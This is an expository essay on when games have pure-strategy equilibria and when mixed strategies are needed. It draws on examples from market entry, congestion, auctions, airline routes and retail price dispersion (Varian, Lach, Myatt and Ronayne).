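Suppose two firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market. A lone entrant earns 1, two entrants lose 1 each, and a firm that stays out gets 0.

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, and exactly one firm enters in each. Both are strict, because the entrant would give up 1 by staying out and the other firm would lose 1 by entering.

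There is also a mixed equilibrium. If each firm enters with probability e, entering is worth (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Staying out is worth 0, so e must be 1/2. Both firms enter a quarter of the time and neither enters a quarter of the time, so the market has the wrong number of firms half the time. Each firm's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it never entered.

The pure equilibria don't require the firms to predict each other precisely. The firm that stays out is right to do so as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to enter. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm must believe the other has exactly a one-half chance of entering. The pure equilibria also stay the same when the payoffs change a little. Even if a lone entrant earns 3 instead of 1, one firm still enters and the other stays out. In the mixed equilibrium, that change makes each firm enter three times in four, so both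 enter and lose money 56 per cent of the time.

The pure equilibria also have a defect, because nothing in the game determines which of two identical firms should enter. Rasmusen raises this problem with Chicken, a game in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and each can keep going or swerve. In each pure equilibrium one keeps going and the other swerves, but the drivers have no way to settle who does which. He suggests that the mixed equilibrium is perhaps the best prediction, because both drivers use the same strategy in it. With his payoffs, each keeps going one time in four, so they crash one time in sixteen. A modeller who prefers the pure equilibria needs some difference between the players that the game leaves out, such as one firm having arrived first.

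### Quantities, roads and potentials

Excluding mixed strategies can leave a game with no equilibrium, as in the 9-to-1 game. Several theorems guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium for large classes of games.

In many economic models, players choose a number from a continuous range. Gerard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan published related theorems in 1952 that guarantee a pure equilibrium in many such games. Each player's set of strategies must be closed, bounded and convex, like the set of all numbers from 0 to 6. Payoffs must be continuous, and each player's payoff must be quasi-concave in that player's own strategy. When the strategy is a single number, quasi-concavity means the payoff never falls and then rises again as the number increases.

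Suppose two firms with no costs choose outputs x and y between 0 and 6, and the price is 12 − x − y. Firm 1 earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest at x = (12 − y)/2. By symmetry, both firms produce 4 and earn 16 in equilibrium. If one firm produced z instead, it would earn 16 − (z − 4)², so the equilibrium is strict. A modeller who considers only pure strategies misses no equilibria in this game, because a fixed output always gives a firm a higher expected profit than randomising over outputs with the same average.

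The proof uses the same idea as Nash's. Quasi-concavity means that a player's best replies form a set without gaps, and continuity means that this set changes without breaks as the others' strategies change, so a fixed-point theorem applies. Nash's theorem is a special case, because any finite game satisfies the conditions once the players can mix. Each player's expected payoff is then a linear function of that player's own probabilities.

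Finite games need a different condition. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal proved that congestion games always have a pure equilibrium. In these games players choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from using each one depends only on how many others use it. Suppose four drivers can each take a bridge or a motorway. The bridge takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and the motorway always takes 25 minutes. In equilibrium two drivers take the bridge and need 20 minutes each. The other two stay on the motorway because a third car on the bridge would need 30 minutes.

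Rosenthal's proof adds up the costs of each facility as if its users had arrived one at a time. With two cars on the bridge, the sum is 10 + 20 for the bridge and 25 + 25 for the motorway, or 80. It is 85 with one or three cars on the bridge and 100 with none or four. When one driver switches roads, the sum changes by the same amount as that driver's time. No driver can therefore save time by switching when the sum is at its lowest, and a finite game must have a lowest sum. The sum differs from the drivers' total time, which is 90 minutes in equilibrium and would be 85 if only one of them took the bridge.

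Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalised this in 1996. They defined a potential as a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes action. The entry game has a potential that equals 1 when exactly one firm enters and 0 otherwise. In any finite game with a potential, players who take turns making moves that improve their own payoffs raise the potential each time, so they must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium.

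The 9-to-1 game cannot have a potential, because its best replies form a cycle. The potential would have to rise at each of the cycle's four moves and still return to its starting value.

### Games in which high actions encourage high actions

Shops that sell similar products often benefit from raising their prices when their rivals do. Games like this, in which a player gains more from a higher action when the others take higher actions, are called games of strategic complements. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed them in general terms in 1990, building on work by Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives.

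Suppose each of two shops can charge up to $40 and does best to charge $10 plus half the other's price. If both start at $40, the best replies are $30, $25, $22.50 and so on towards $20. If both start at nothing, they are $10, $15, $17.50 and so on, also towards $20. In games like this, the sequence from the top can only fall and the sequence from the bottom can only rise, so they approach the highest and lowest pure equilibria, which here are the same. Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem gives the same result without quasi-concave payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a wide range of learning processes end up between these two equilibria.

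*Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities* (Echenique, 2003) proves that when each player in such a game chooses a single number, the highest and lowest equilibria remain pure even if players can mix. Mixed equilibria may still exist between them. According to *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* (Echenique and Edlin, 2004), economists who modelled price competition ignored these mixed equilibria because they lacked methods for analysing them, not because they knew the equilibria were poor predictions.

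Echenique and Edlin show that in some games, slightly wrong beliefs lead players away from the mixed equilibrium. In their example, Battle of the Sexes, two people choose between the opera and a boxing match. One prefers the opera and the other the boxing match, but both get something from either if they go together and nothing if they go to different places. In the mixed equilibrium, one chooses the opera with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3. If each thinks the other is slightly more likely to choose the opera than this, both choose it. They then see that they were right, become more confident, and choose it again.

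Their proof assumes that players choose the best reply to their current beliefs and do not lower their expectations after seeing actions at least as high as any they had thought possible. Because the players mix, each can raise their expectations slightly without expecting any new action. When complements are strict, every best reply to the raised expectations is at least as high as the highest action in the original mixture. Each player then sees the other take a high action, does not lower their expectations, and acts high again in the next round. This holds whenever at least two players mix. Harsanyi's purified version of the equilibrium is also unstable if the private payoff differences are small enough compared with the error in beliefs.

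The result covers the entry game if we call entering the high action for firm 1 and staying out the high action for firm 2, because a higher action by either firm then makes a higher action by the other more attractive. Echenique and Edlin conclude that, leaving aside exceptional payoffs, a mixed equilibrium in a two-by-two game is either the only equilibrium or unstable. The theorem gives no reason to reject the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies or the 9-to-1 game, where it is the only equilibrium.

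An equilibrium is unstable here if some small errors in belief grow, though others may not. For example, two firms with identical beliefs could keep entering together and staying out together, like the two people who keep colliding in the corridor, and their beliefs would approach one half. Still, Andrew McLennan observes that economists generally reject plainly unstable equilibria, and he gives the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes as an example.

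### Crowds and auctions

David Schmeidler proved in 1973 that a pure equilibrium exists in games with so many players that no individual affects the share of players taking each action. His model has a continuum of players, each with finitely many actions, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and these shares.

The proof purifies a mixed equilibrium, as in games with private signals. It gives each player one action from their own mixture while keeping the population shares the same, so each player's action is still a best reply. Balder notes that Schmeidler used a result of Aumann's for this step.

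Fixed shares of a population playing pure strategies can replace randomisation only if every player is one of many. In Rasmusen's example, a government wants to aid poor people only if they look for work, and they look for work only if they cannot rely on aid. In the mixed equilibrium, each person looks for work with probability 1/5. If there are many people, a fixed fifth of them can look for work every time and the rest never, so none of them needs to randomise. (Their number must be a multiple of five, unless the modeller assumes a continuum.) But the government, which must treat everyone alike, still has to give aid with probability 1/2.

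Auctions have pure equilibria for a different reason, which is that bidders know different things. Suppose two bidders each have a private value between 0 and 1 for a painting, with every value equally likely, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80 per cent of the time and has an expected profit of 0.32. Bidding 0.3 or 0.5 would reduce the expected profit to 0.30.

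Susan Athey's 2001 theorem shows that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists in auctions and other games where a player with a higher private signal gains more from a higher action, provided that the others' actions also rise with their signals. If only a few bids are possible, a strategy that rises with the signal is a list of cutoffs, such as the value above which a bidder moves from a bid of 0.25 to one of 0.5. Under Athey's condition, the best-reply lists form a convex set, so the same kind of fixed-point theorem that Nash used gives an equilibrium. Taking finer and finer sets of possible bids then leads to an equilibrium with continuous bids. In 2011 Philip Reny extended the result to players with several signals and several actions, such as bidders for many items, by replacing convexity with the weaker requirement that the set of best replies can shrink continuously to a point. In these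 equilibria, nearly every bidder has a reason for their bid, unlike in purification by signals that have no effect on payoffs.

### Which airlines serve a route?

Economists who study real markets can usually see which firms have entered but not what each firm would earn, so they try to infer profits from the entry decisions. In the early 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, and separately Steven Berry, did this with models like the entry game.

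Models with only pure strategies let researchers predict the number of firms in a market using standard statistical methods. When two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that is profitable for only one, there are two pure equilibria, and exactly one firm enters in each. A researcher can therefore predict the number of entrants without knowing which equilibrium the firms are in. This no longer works if the firms may be playing the mixed equilibrium, because the same payoffs can then produce no entrants, one or two.

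Excluding mixtures also affects what researchers conclude about profits. Suppose that 25 of 100 similar markets have no firm, 50 have one and 25 have two. A researcher who considers only pure equilibria will conclude that the markets differ in some way the data do not show, with some too poor for any firm and others able to support two. But all 100 markets could have the payoffs in the table, with the firms mixing. Researchers usually justify excluding mixtures by assuming that each market is in a long-run equilibrium. This is reasonable if entry is easy to reverse, since two firms that both entered by bad luck would be losing money, and one would probably leave.

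Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, follow Bresnahan, Reiss and Berry in excluding mixed equilibria, but allow some firms to affect their rivals' profits more than others. They studied 2,742 airport pairs in the United States, treating American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players and the remaining airlines as two groups. When firms differ in this way, even pure equilibria can differ in the number of entrants, since a route might support either one large airline or two small ones.

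Ciliberto and Tamer deal with this by calculating bounds. Suppose that, given some assumed profits, the only equilibrium on 30 per cent of routes is for American to fly alone, and that this is one of several equilibria on another 20 per cent. American should then fly alone on between 30 and 50 per cent of routes. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the assumed profits are wrong. This gives a range of possible profits instead of a single estimate, but the researcher does not have to guess how firms choose between equilibria.

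The same procedure could include mixed equilibria by counting every outcome that a mixture might produce as possible. Ciliberto and Tamer left them out to keep the computation simple. In the entry game, including them would make all four outcomes possible, so the bounds would be wider and researchers would learn less about profits from the data. Ciliberto and Tamer also note that a market could have only a mixed equilibrium under some estimated profits, though this never happened in their application. It could happen if a small airline wanted to avoid a large one, but the large one earned a profit only where the small one flew.

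### Sales that have to be unpredictable

Some models make no prediction if mixed strategies are excluded. In *A Model of Sales* (1980), Varian tried to explain why shops keep changing their prices. In his model, some customers know every shop's price and buy from the cheapest, while the rest choose a shop at random.

Varian works out an example with two shops, given here in dollars. Each shop has a fixed cost of $1,000 and no other costs. There are 3,000 customers, each willing to pay up to $1 for one item. Of these, 1,000 are informed, and the other 2,000 split evenly between the shops.

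No pair of definite prices is stable. If both shops charge 80 cents, each gets 1,500 customers and takes in $1,200. A shop that cuts its price to 79 cents gets all the informed customers and takes in $1,580. The shops then keep undercutting each other until the price nears 50 cents. At that point a shop takes in more by charging its 1,000 uninformed customers a dollar each. The other can then raise its price to 99 cents, and the undercutting starts again.

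In equilibrium, each shop draws its price at random from the range between 50 cents and $1. The chance that a shop's price is above p is 1/p − 1, and every price in the range brings in the same expected revenue.

| Price | Chance that the other shop charges more | Expected customers | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 100% | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.60 | 67% | 1,667 | $1,000 |
| $0.80 | 25% | 1,250 | $1,000 |
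| $1.00 | 0% | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The $1,000 just covers the fixed cost, because Varian assumes that new shops open until none makes a profit. Uninformed customers pay 69 cents on average and informed ones 61 cents. (Varian's paper gives 31 cents for the informed, which cannot be right, because no shop charges less than 50. His formula leaves out the fact that either shop may be the cheaper one.)

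In equilibrium, no single price can have a positive probability. If one did, shops would sometimes tie at that price, and a shop could gain by charging slightly less. The model also predicts that a rise in the number of uninformed customers raises the average price they pay but lowers the price informed customers pay, because it attracts more shops.

The shops' prices must keep changing, or customers would learn which shop was cheaper, but the shops don't have to randomise. In a similar two-shop model, Lubensky (2014) shows in *Purification* that small private differences in cost can produce almost the same spread of prices.

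Varian supported the model with a casual observation that large chains such as Sears often sold appliances at the regular price or at a big discount, but rarely at a price in between. He accepted that this was hardly conclusive.

### How shops' prices move

Lach (2002), in *Existence and Persistence of Price Dispersion*, tested the idea with monthly prices that Israel's statistics office had collected for its price index. He followed a refrigerator, frozen chicken, coffee and flour for 48 months. About 38 shops a month reported a price for the refrigerator, and about 14 for coffee. After he removed the effects of the month, city, type of shop and each shop's average price, the middle half of the remaining prices still spanned about 3 per cent for the refrigerator and 5 to 9 per cent for the foods.

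Lach then ranked the shops by price each month and divided them into quarters. A shop in the cheapest quarter was still there the next month 43 per cent of the time for coffee, 51 per cent for chicken, 71 per cent for flour and 78 per cent for the refrigerator. Over six months, a shop had about a 30 to 35 per cent chance of being in the same quarter, not much more than the 25 per cent expected by chance. After four to six months, a shop's earlier rank no longer helped to predict its current one.

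As Varian had argued, customers therefore could not rely on a shop to stay cheap. But if shops drew a new price every month, as the model literally implies, they would stay in the same price quartile from one month to the next only 25 per cent of the time. Real shops did so much more often. Lach's method may also exaggerate the movement, because subtracting each shop's average price removed any permanent difference between cheap and expensive shops. When he repeated the analysis with the original prices, shops still changed places, though somewhat less often.

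Changes in rank also do not prove that shops randomise strategically. Shops' costs might have risen and fallen independently, although Lach doubted that such shocks could be large and frequent enough to explain the results. He warned that his findings do not fully justify a strategic interpretation.

Kaplan, Menzio and colleagues (2019) separated temporary price differences from lasting ones. Some shops are more expensive than others overall, and they found that nearly all of this difference is lasting. Most variation, however, comes from particular goods that are cheap in one shop and expensive in another, even after allowing for each shop's overall price level. About two-thirds of this variation is temporary and one-third is lasting. The lasting part makes up about 30 per cent of all price dispersion, which implies about 60 per cent for the temporary part. The random sales in Varian's model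 could explain much of the temporary part, but not the lasting part, since customers could learn where a particular good is always cheap.

A laboratory allows a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the shops' costs and the customers' information. *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, used a related model by Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd, in which the only equilibrium also has dispersed prices. Theories of learning predict that this equilibrium is stable for one set of parameters and unstable for another. Subjects' prices were close to the equilibrium distribution in the stable case, but higher than predicted in the unstable one. As in the same researchers' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the mixed equilibrium predicted play better when learning was predicted to lead people to it.

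### Pure strategies for price competition

Some economists have looked for models of price dispersion that don't need random prices. Myatt and Ronayne (2026), in *Stable Price Dispersion*, object that a shop that drew its price at random would regret it as soon as it saw its rival's price. Suppose the shops in Varian's example draw prices of 90 and 60 cents. The shop charging 90 cents earns $900, but could earn $1,180 by cutting its price to 59 cents. Varian's equilibrium requires the shop to leave its price alone, although shops can usually change their prices quickly.

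In an earlier version, *A Theory of Stable Price Dispersion*, Myatt and Ronayne had firms choose list prices first and then retail prices no higher than those. A shop can easily offer a discount from its list price but cannot easily charge more. In Varian's example, this gives list prices of $1 and 50 cents. The more expensive shop takes $1,000 from its uninformed customers and would gain nothing by undercutting 50 cents. The cheaper shop sells to 2,000 people and also takes $1,000. If it listed 60 cents instead, the other shop could profitably undercut it with a special offer.

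The shops take the same revenue as in the mixed equilibrium, but neither has any reason to change its price. They use only pure strategies on the path they actually follow, though mixed strategies still help explain why the cheaper shop doesn't raise its list price. If it raised that price to 60 cents, no pair of definite retail prices would be stable, and the shops would have to randomise below their list prices. Each would then expect to take $1,000, so the cheaper shop would gain nothing from the increase.

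*Myopic Oligopoly Pricing* (2024) keeps the game in which firms with limited capacity set prices, but changes the definition of a solution. The new solution matches the pure Nash equilibria when capacities are large or small. At intermediate capacities, where no pure Nash equilibrium exists, it gives a range of prices that includes every price used in the mixed equilibrium. A modeller can then avoid mixed strategies, but does not learn the probabilities that the mixed equilibrium gives to those prices.

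Myatt and Ronayne's model also makes predictions that a model of random draws does not, such as higher prices at shops with more captive customers. It fits the lasting price differences in Kaplan and colleagues' data better than Varian's model does. It fits Lach's shops less well, because their price rankings changed within months. A model with stable prices could explain those changes only if the shops' costs or customers changed just as often.
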